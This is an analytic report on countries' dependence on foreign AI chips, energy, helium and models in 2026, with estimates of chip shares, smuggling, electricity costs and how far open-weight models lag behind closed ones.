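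The list covers only about 10–20% of the world's capacity, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries' AI industries. Its snapshot for March 2025 has 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, or nearly eight to one, while shares of 75% and 15% imply five to one. In such a small sample, finding or missing a few large systems can change the result a great deal. Chinese systems are also more likely to be missing, because Chinese operators disclose less. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using the same data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

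In October 2026 Epoch AI produced a better estimate, reported in its *Geopolitics of AI*, by combining customs records with data on domestic production. It found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined, nearly twice their share in the older estimate. This method doesn't depend on companies announcing their supercomputers, but customs records don't accurately capture smuggled chips.

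Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five American companies' share is almost the same as the share of compute located in the United States, but the two shares don't cover all the same chips, because some of the companies' chips are abroad and the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX.

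*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and identifies each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides its cloud service. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, and companies from the host country 11%. In 26 countries, all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator was American, and in eight it was all Chinese.

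These figures are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share of their sample could be as high as 84%. Their search method may also have inflated the American share. They asked an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, and a deal with Microsoft gets more press coverage than a local firm's server hall. They stopped collecting data in 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

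### Nvidia in government-backed projects

Governments that build their own data centres can avoid foreign cloud companies, but they still have to buy chips. CNAS tracks 184 government-backed AI projects and finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of those that build infrastructure. The 45% is a minimum because many projects do not disclose their chips. For example, CNAS lists a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research without naming its chips.

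Counterpoint Research, a market research company, reached a much higher figure in August 2026. It found that 92.4% of more than 170 national AI models in 55 countries, excluding the United States and China, used Nvidia chips for training or inference (Park, 2026, *Sovereign AI Around the World Is Tied to Nvidia*, on the South Korean site iNews24). AMD had 4.1% and Cerebras 1.7%. Both are also American, so a government that switched to either would still need Washington's permission to buy. The total share under American jurisdiction is about 98%.

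Park describes South Korea as a partial exception. The Korean companies Moreh and Upstage use AMD chips, and the domestic chipmaker Rebellions is making progress in inference through a partnership with SK Telecom. Of the three, only Rebellions reduces dependence on American chip designers. But SK Telecom trained A.X K1, one of the country's national models, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s over about 73 days.

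The UAE has more chips but less domestic technology. CNAS records a $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud in Abu Dhabi, where the American company Oracle runs more than 4,000 Nvidia processors for the government. Far larger purchases may follow. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a May 2025 agreement that provided for a five-gigawatt campus and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

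### Lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging

The three-level measure stops at the company that sells the chip. Nvidia is American, so the United States looks self-sufficient, but Nvidia does not make its chips. An AI chip contains logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data near the logic dies and deliver it fast enough to keep them working. Both sit on an interposer, a base with thousands of tiny wires that connect the two. Making the chip requires printing the logic, stacking the memory and then joining all the parts in a step called advanced packaging.

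**Lithography.** ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore has to use longer-wavelength light and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce comparable lithography machines of its own until after 2030.

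Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes simpler chips for cars and phones, is lower, at about 66%. That figure comes from an unsigned online chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, so it is only a rough guide.

SK Hynix of South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Nvidia uses, followed by Samsung and the American company Micron, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. The same unsigned chart gives SK Hynix 57–62% of the world market and Samsung 22%, so South Korean companies have roughly four fifths. Memory has also become the most expensive part of the chip. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

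**Packaging.** TSMC also dominates this step, with a process it calls CoWoS. In 2026 its largest packages cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and the company plans to reach 14 times in 2028. Larger packages let designers put more logic and memory into one chip.

Customers everywhere compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging lines, so a country can run short of chips even if no one cuts off its supply. Before licensing sales of H200 chips to China, the US government requires evidence that the sales will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

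The United States depends heavily on foreign AI-related goods. Its imports of them have tripled since 2023, according to research by the insurer Allianz Trade that The Asset reported in *AI rewires trade*. Asian economies account for 65% of the world's exports of such goods. Demand for AI hardware has pushed Taiwan past mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States, Thailand Business News reported in *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026).

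The United States can order ASML and many other foreign suppliers to stop selling to other countries, but that power would not keep Taiwan's chip factories running through an earthquake or a blockade. Epoch AI simulated a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and a broader trade rupture, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such disruptions as the United States. This ratio does not measure absolute losses, which could still be large for the United States.

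### How to count China's own chips

China is the only country besides the United States with a large domestic supply of AI accelerators, most of them from Huawei. Depending on what we count, it can appear nearly self-sufficient or hardly self-sufficient at all. In Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, two simple counts give very different results.

| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
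|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | about 25% |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | just under 4% |

The gap between the rows comes from the chips themselves. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's average chip this year does nearly four times as many as an H100.

Even the 4% includes foreign parts. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from how many chips each source of memory could support. About 750,000 of the 1.5 million probably use slower memory from the Chinese company CXMT, and 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 rely on Samsung memory stockpiled before controls took effect or on HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. A third of the year's chips therefore depend on memory that Huawei may be unable to buy again. If it used only Chinese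 HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its entire domestic supply that year, it would still reach only about 11%.

An examination of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Counting that chip as Chinese because of its brand would treat Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturing as Chinese self-sufficiency.

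Software reduces the usable total further. Huawei's tools for programming its chips, CANN, are much less developed than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, which has had many years to mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Some Chinese companies say they already train models without Western chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

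Counting operations per second may also understate how useful Huawei's chips are for some work. Running a model often depends more on how fast data moves out of memory than on arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip of 2026 costs about $20,000. At that price, it would match a $40,000 Nvidia chip in memory speed per dollar, though the Nvidia chip would do about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore a better substitute for Nvidia's when serving a chatbot than when training a frontier model.

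Other estimates of Huawei's output agree on its share of Nvidia's computing power but not on the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips matches a figure that the Wall Street Journal reported from Huawei's own plans, and Huawei's share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, assumed two million chips, which it considered very generous to Huawei, and still arrived at 4%. CFR expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

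These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia and do not measure self-sufficiency. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also sell accelerators, and Nvidia is not America's only supplier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year. To measure China's dependence, we should divide the chips it makes by the chips it uses. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output would add about 44% to that stock, at a time when the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. China can expand using only domestic chips, but far more slowly than its rivals.

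### What smuggling does to the numbers

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. It reached this range in two ways. It collected allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undiscovered cases. It also estimated how many chips dealers were reselling inside China. The same chips should appear in both, and the two estimates overlap substantially. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

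Smuggling distorts all three levels of the measure. The median estimate of smuggled chips is about 4% of the world total, which would raise the Chinese share of ownership from just over 5% to about 9%. The top of the range would raise it to about 14%. Counts of cloud regions miss these chips. One expert interviewed for the census argued that a public cloud provider would not risk its relationship with Nvidia by advertising illegal chips, so buyers probably put them in private clusters.

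Chips that pass through a third country can also make that country look better supplied than it is. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as a sign of smuggling. Smuggled memory distorts the data further because it ends up inside Huawei chips that look domestically made.

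Some of the shortage is China's own choice. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Measured in H100 equivalents, that stockpile is roughly two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in other countries, and neither customs records nor smuggling estimates count that use.

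### The four measures for five countries

Installed chips keep working after a ban on sales, so the time to loss is long for a country that only wants to keep existing services running. It is much shorter for one that wants to keep up with growth elsewhere. When the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a country that adds none has 38% of its former share after one year and 15% after two. Rented chips don't give a country this extra time.

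The shares below are for advanced accelerators, and one chip can count towards several states' shares. The substitutes and times are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Country | Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | Best substitute | Time to loss | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Taiwan: almost all fabrication. South Korea: most HBM. | Chips from factories on American soil, in smaller numbers | Months for new data centres, years for existing ones | Years, to build factories and packaging lines |
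| China | United States: the Nvidia chips in its stock, including the smuggled third | Huawei's Ascend chips, better for running models than training them | The loss has begun, and grows as foreign memory runs out | After 2030 for chips that match Nvidia's |
| South Korea | United States and Taiwan: each close to 100% | Rebellions' chips, for inference | Years for chips it owns, minutes for rented ones | Years |
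| UAE | United States and Taiwan: each close to 100% | Huawei's chips, if China can spare any | Minutes where an American company runs the cloud, months for planned expansion | Years |
| United Kingdom | United States and Taiwan: each close to 100% | Older chips already in the country | Years for chips it owns, minutes for rented ones | Years |

South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom have almost identical entries in the supplier column, but a cut-off would affect them differently. South Korea could threaten to retaliate, because American chip designers need its memory chips. The UAE's plans depend far more on future deliveries, so a refused export licence would hurt them long before any installed chip failed. The United Kingdom rents much of its AI from American clouds. Buying more accelerators for a public data centre would help it withstand a ban on chip sales, but would do little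 for a hospital whose AI assistant runs on those clouds.

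## When does energy make a country dependent?

Most countries generate nearly all the electricity their data centres use. They trade some power over cables, but they don't ship it across oceans as they do chips. They therefore depend on other countries mainly for fuel and for the turbines, transformers and batteries needed to expand supply. Long waits for a grid connection can add to this dependence by pushing AI developers to build abroad, which leaves the country renting foreign computers.

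### Imported fuel

To measure dependence on foreign fuel, we multiply each fuel's share of electricity generation by the proportion of that fuel the country imports, then add these up. According to the UK government's *Energy Trends and Prices statistical release* (2026), gas provided 33.3% of the electricity from major producers, renewables 53.7% and nuclear 12.3%. If half the gas came from abroad, imported gas would generate about 17% of that electricity. Taiwan and South Korea import almost all their fossil fuel, so their dependence on it roughly equals the share of their electricity that comes from coal, gas and oil.

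The measure ignores storage, which varies widely between fuels. American power stations held about 120 days' supply of coal in August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is harder to store, so importers usually keep only weeks of supply.

In 2026 a war tested how well importers could cope with losing gas supply. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for Qatar's gas. The closure removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). The agency found that large economies adapted by buying LNG from new plants, particularly in North America, and by burning more coal.

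Wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. They hardly changed in the United States, which produces its own gas. Bangladesh and Pakistan could not afford the higher prices and cut their electricity use. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Japan was sensitive to the shock, while Bangladesh was vulnerable to it.

### Equipment and grid connections

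A country with plenty of fuel still needs equipment to turn it into power for a new data centre. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives typical waiting times for this equipment.

| What a new site needs | Typical wait | Who controls the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years | Manufacturers in several countries |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Mostly Japanese, German and American companies |
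| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | Domestic network operators and regulators |

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova make about two thirds of the world's gas turbines, according to the blog Daily Planet. If they split that share equally, Hirschman's index for turbines would be about 0.4. The three companies are subject to the governments of Japan, Germany and the United States, which are allies, so the index greatly understates how much of the supply they could cut off by jointly refusing to sell.

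Supply is more concentrated for some materials in the equipment. According to the IEA, China refines 95% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics, which gives gallium a score of at least 0.95. A country could avoid turbines by building solar farms and batteries, but it would probably buy many of the panels and batteries from China. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that trade restrictions have already affected battery components and the minerals used in power electronics.

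A ban on sales of turbines and transformers leaves existing equipment running, so, as with chips, it mainly slows growth. Waits for grid connections can slow growth even without a ban. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many will never open, because developers often propose more sites than they build.

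Some American developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by generating power from gas on site. The IEA calculates that they need 30–70% more generating capacity than their data centres use, partly because the load varies widely. They also have to compete for scarce turbines.

### Power for 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a country wants a site with 100,000 accelerators. Each one needs about 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, though the newest chips can draw more. The site therefore needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and running at full power all year it would use 1.1 to 1.6 terawatt-hours.

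A 130–180 MW load from AI servers would be about 0.3–0.4% of peak demand in Britain. On a small grid with a peak of 1,000 MW and average demand of 600 MW, it would be 13–18% of the peak and would raise average demand by 22–30%. The IEA reports that the load of AI servers can repeatedly swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. On the small grid, that could mean a sudden change of 65–90 MW, so the operator would need batteries or other fast reserves.

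The price that large, energy-intensive factories pay is the best match for the yearly bill. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports the IEA's averages for 2024.

| Place | Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly cost at 130 MW | Yearly cost at 180 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 4.7 cents | $54 million | $74 million |
| United States | 6.3 cents | $72 million | $99 million |
| China | 7.7 cents | $88 million | $121 million |
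| European Union | 11.5 cents | $131 million | $181 million |

European prices were still about double American ones in 2025, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. Other official averages differ greatly because they cover smaller customers. The American average for all industrial users was 9.64 cents in August 2026. In Britain, extra-large manufacturing users paid around 12 pence in 2025 and small ones over 25 pence, according to the innovation charity Nesta. A government comparing its prices with another country's should check that both figures cover customers of similar size.

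The site costs $59–82 million a year more to run in Europe than in the United States, which is about 1% of its capital cost. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, or roughly $5–9 billion for this site. If the owner writes the site off over five years, a year spent waiting for power with everything installed costs about 20 times as much as the extra running cost. Time to connect is therefore usually a better measure of energy constraints on an AI site than price.

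### Does energy give middle powers leverage?

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that energy "may give middle powers the highest potential leverage" of any input to sovereign AI. It thinks energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. The Gulf states can offer cheap fossil fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates, so data centres there need less electricity for cooling.

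Cheap electricity alone gives a country little bargaining power. Free electricity would save the owner of our example site $72–99 million a year at American prices, little more than 1% of what the site cost to build. Ireland had the European Union's highest business electricity prices in late 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in Europe* (2026), yet it is still one of Europe's main data centre hubs. S&P Global, a financial data company, expects access to energy to help determine whether national computing is feasible and what it costs. Our calculation supports the point about feasibility much more than the one about cost.

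A country that can supply a gigawatt in two years has more to offer a developer who might wait five to ten years elsewhere. But this advantage shrinks as other countries expand their grids, and far more countries can compete to offer power than can offer advanced chips.

The Gulf states show the difference between depending on another country for energy and depending on it for chips. The IEA counts almost 10 GW of planned data centres in the Middle East, and the very large projects alone add up to about ten times the region's existing capacity. At the IEA's capital costs, 10 GW would require $400–500 billion of investment, much of it for imported chips. If the UAE refused to supply power, American companies would have to build elsewhere, probably later. But the UAE would be left with power stations and empty buildings if Washington refused to license the chips, and it has already accepted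 American conditions to get them.

Once a data centre is running, the host country gains some leverage because it could seize the site or cut off its power. But it would then struggle to get replacement chips. The war has also made the Gulf a riskier place to build, and the IEA notes that data centres have come under attack in conflict zones.

Taiwan and South Korea are in the opposite position, with little fuel but a central role in making chips. When Qatar's gas stopped, other exporters replaced much of it, but no other company could replace TSMC as quickly. Memory is also likely to limit AI growth before energy does. The IEA cites estimates that production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. While that limit holds, extra electricity in the Gulf affects where new servers go but not how many are built, and South Korea's memory makers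 are in a stronger position than the countries competing to host the servers.

Chatham House's claim fits countries such as Norway and Canada best. They have electricity to offer but control no chokepoint in chipmaking, so energy may well be their strongest bargaining asset. It would still give them little protection against a government that controls chip exports.

### Did the 2026 disruption reach chipmakers?

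The war also threatened chipmakers' supply of helium, which producers extract mainly while processing natural gas. Chip factories use it to cool equipment and flush out residue. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes the physicist Moses Chan, who said neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025 and the United States about 44%, according to US Geological Survey figures in Mexico Business News' *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production* (2026). Hirschman's index for world production is about 0.57, but individual buyers' purchases were much more concentrated. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*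 (2026). South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*.

Chipmakers' helium stocks were also small compared with the time repairs could take. Tom's Hardware quotes a helium consultant who said chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, although a Taiwanese analyst estimated that TSMC had enough for several months. Iranian strikes damaged Qatari production lines that could take years to rebuild, according to the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*. If repairing Qatar's plant had been the only way to restore supply, many chip factories would have run short by the summer.

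More than eight months after the Iran war began, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down. The analyst Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, had predicted in March that the loss of helium would barely affect chip sales because the industry's supply managers react quickly. By July the United States was the largest helium supplier to all three of the economies named in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Chipmakers could also outbid most other users, though they paid more for helium. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

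This is decent evidence that the shortage did not stop chipmaking, but it doesn't rule out smaller losses. Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected chipmakers to cut less profitable chips before AI chips, so a shortage might not show up in AI chip sales. The fuel shock seems to have affected chipmakers mainly through higher costs. The two countries that the IEA singles out for cutting electricity use, Bangladesh and Pakistan, do not make advanced chips.

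The switch to American helium created a new dependence. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them in July, which left buyers with fewer alternatives. Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) describes the danger of again relying on one source. The United States already has legal power over chip designs and lithography machines, and it could now withhold helium too.

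### The four measures for five countries

The table covers only fuel for existing power stations. The entries are rough judgements based on the evidence above and each country's usual sources of power.

| Country | Supplier share by controlling jurisdiction | Best substitute | Time to loss | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Close to 0% foreign | Its own gas and coal | Little foreign fuel to lose | Little foreign fuel to replace |
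| China | Low, because most power comes from domestic coal and renewables | More coal and solar | Months | Weeks to months |
| South Korea | Almost all fossil fuel is foreign, but from many states | Gas and coal from other exporters, and nuclear power | Weeks for gas, months for coal | Weeks to months, at a higher price |
| UAE | Qatar: the gas it sends by pipeline | Its own gas, nuclear and solar power | Days for piped gas | Months to years for more domestic gas |
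| United Kingdom | Norway and LNG exporters: part of the gas behind a third of its power | Other LNG, wind power and cables from Europe | Days to weeks in winter | Weeks, at a higher price |

For new data centres, the countries differ more in equipment than in fuel. China makes its own transformers and batteries and refines most of the world's gallium, but it buys advanced gas turbines abroad. The United States has a major turbine maker but depends on China for gallium. South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom would wait years if foreign turbine makers stopped selling to them. In the United Kingdom, a new site may wait even longer for its grid connection, which the British government can speed up without any other country's permission.

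## How dependent are countries on foreign models?

A country with enough chips and electricity still needs a model to run on them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, come from the United States and China. Other countries can pay to use a hosted model over the internet, download an open-weight model and run it domestically, or build a national model by further training a foreign one. If the supplier cut off access, the damage would be very different in each case.

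### Who can stop a model

The developer, the cloud company and any government with authority over either can each stop a hosted model such as the Manchester hospital's assistant. A government order can take effect within days, as one did when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026.

If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead, it could lose only later versions.

National models usually start from a foreign open-weight model, called the base. Developers fine-tune it by training it a little further on a smaller collection of text, for example in Thai or Greek. The finished model is as hard to recall as any other downloaded copy. But fine-tuning changes only the weights of that base, so developers have to repeat much of the work whenever they move to a newer one. If the supplier stops publishing models, the national model stops benefiting from the supplier's progress.

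The largest open-weight models need so much hardware that customers usually rent them from a cloud provider. If that provider suspends a customer, the customer can use the same weights through another provider.

| How a country uses the model | Who abroad can stop it | How fast | What the country still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted model | Developer, cloud provider, or either one's government | Minutes to days | Its own data, if it kept a copy |
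| Foreign open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Cloud provider or its government | Minutes to days | The same weights, which it can run elsewhere |
| Foreign open-weight model at home | Nobody, for the current version | The loss comes with the next version | A working model that gradually falls behind |
| National model on a foreign base | Nobody, for the current version | The loss comes with the next version | A working national model and the data used to adapt it |

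Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, may be an exception to the last row. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and a reportedly proprietary base model. If that is right, Kazakhstan can't download a newer base model from a public website and needs 01.AI's continued help.

### How much use depends on foreign closed models?

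The most direct measure of dependence is the share of a country's AI use served by foreign closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. There are no reliable national figures for this share. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) points out that governments disclose their purchases of language-model services less often than their own model projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to commercial models, so it provides good evidence about the models governments build but little evidence about the ones their staff use every day.

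A government could measure its own use of foreign models, but the result would depend on whether it counted spending or requests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. If a ministry sent 10% of its requests to an American closed model and 90% to an open-weight model at a fiftieth of the price, the American model would receive about 85% of the spending. The ministry would look heavily dependent on the American model by spending but nearly independent of it by requests.

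Neither auditor would know whether the 10% includes the ministry's most important work. A better survey would count requests by task and record which tasks the ministry could not suspend for a week.

### Where national models come from

The data on the origin of national models is much better. CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects outside the United States and China, and 25 of them disclose a base model. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25, and France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second. Three fifths of the foreign base models are American.

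Llama's share depends on the denominator. It is the base for 56% of the projects that disclose one, and for at least 22% of all model projects, since some keep their base secret. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's compilers, counted each use of a base separately in January 2026, because a project can use several. Llama had 14 of the 36 uses, or 39%. By the same count, American models had about 64%, Mistral 19% and Alibaba's Qwen 14%, which gives a Hirschman index of about 0.68 by country. That score describes how concentrated the supply of new bases is, and doesn't imply that the US government could switch off two thirds of the world's national models.

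Llama's count was 14 in both January and June, so its lead comes from older projects. Chinese models were nearly absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries. Qwen is used in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. The UAE's project is K2-Think, which the university MBZUAI and the company G42 released in September 2025. A few months earlier, an agreement had been reached to build a huge campus of American chips in Abu Dhabi. The UAE therefore depends on the United States for its chips and on China for the base of one of its best-known models.

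CNAS says about 40% of model projects train from scratch, but the index lists only 21 out of roughly 63, or a third. The higher figure may include projects that train one model from scratch and adapt a foreign base for another. There were four of these in January, and including them raises the share to about 40%.

CNAS calls a model "trained from scratch" if its developers trained new base weights. Such a model doesn't need a foreign base model, but it can still depend on other foreign inputs. For example, SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 on Nvidia chips, and developers could also use text that a foreign model had generated.

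These models are also weaker. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. A small model can still be better for a particular task. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and the resulting model translates the canton's confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

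Projects can also switch base models. According to Lawfare, Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch and based the second on Llama 3. The project has also used Qwen. Switching takes time and money, but SEA-LION's history suggests it is much easier than replacing a chip supplier.

### How far behind is the best substitute?

If a country loses access to American closed models, its best substitute is usually an open-weight model. Analysts describe that model's quality as a lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score on some test.

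*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the time, 368.

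The lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag later reached 93 days although the model had not got worse. Raschka counts only models that the public can use and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Epoch AI used a similar method for cybersecurity and found a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the 157 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and the 162 of GPT-5.5, from April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The estimate of six to seven months comes from those two dates. Some scores rest on only a few tests, and the lag may have changed because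 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after Epoch AI made the comparison.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months, using data on task length from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

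Estimates of how far open models lag can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so secret questions are probably a better guide to how models perform on unpublished work.

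Forecasts of how far open models lag behind closed ones are less reliable than measurements. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. He doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a related index. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models would catch up if both rates continued, but Dborin's line is a good reason to be wary of assuming they will.

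### Why months can misstate the loss

A three-month lag leaves open models further behind in capability when closed models are improving quickly. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long.

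The loss also depends on what a country uses the model for. The hospital would barely notice if its assistant were only as good as the best model of last September, because that model could already summarise patient notes. A security agency might notice a large difference. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights.

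| Test in July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code they chose through flaws in a browser engine, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

On the first test, the substitute could not do the hardest job at all. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the table overstates what an ordinary customer would have lost, but it is about right for a government agency with special access to those models.

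Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and publishing work, with one attempt at each. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those.

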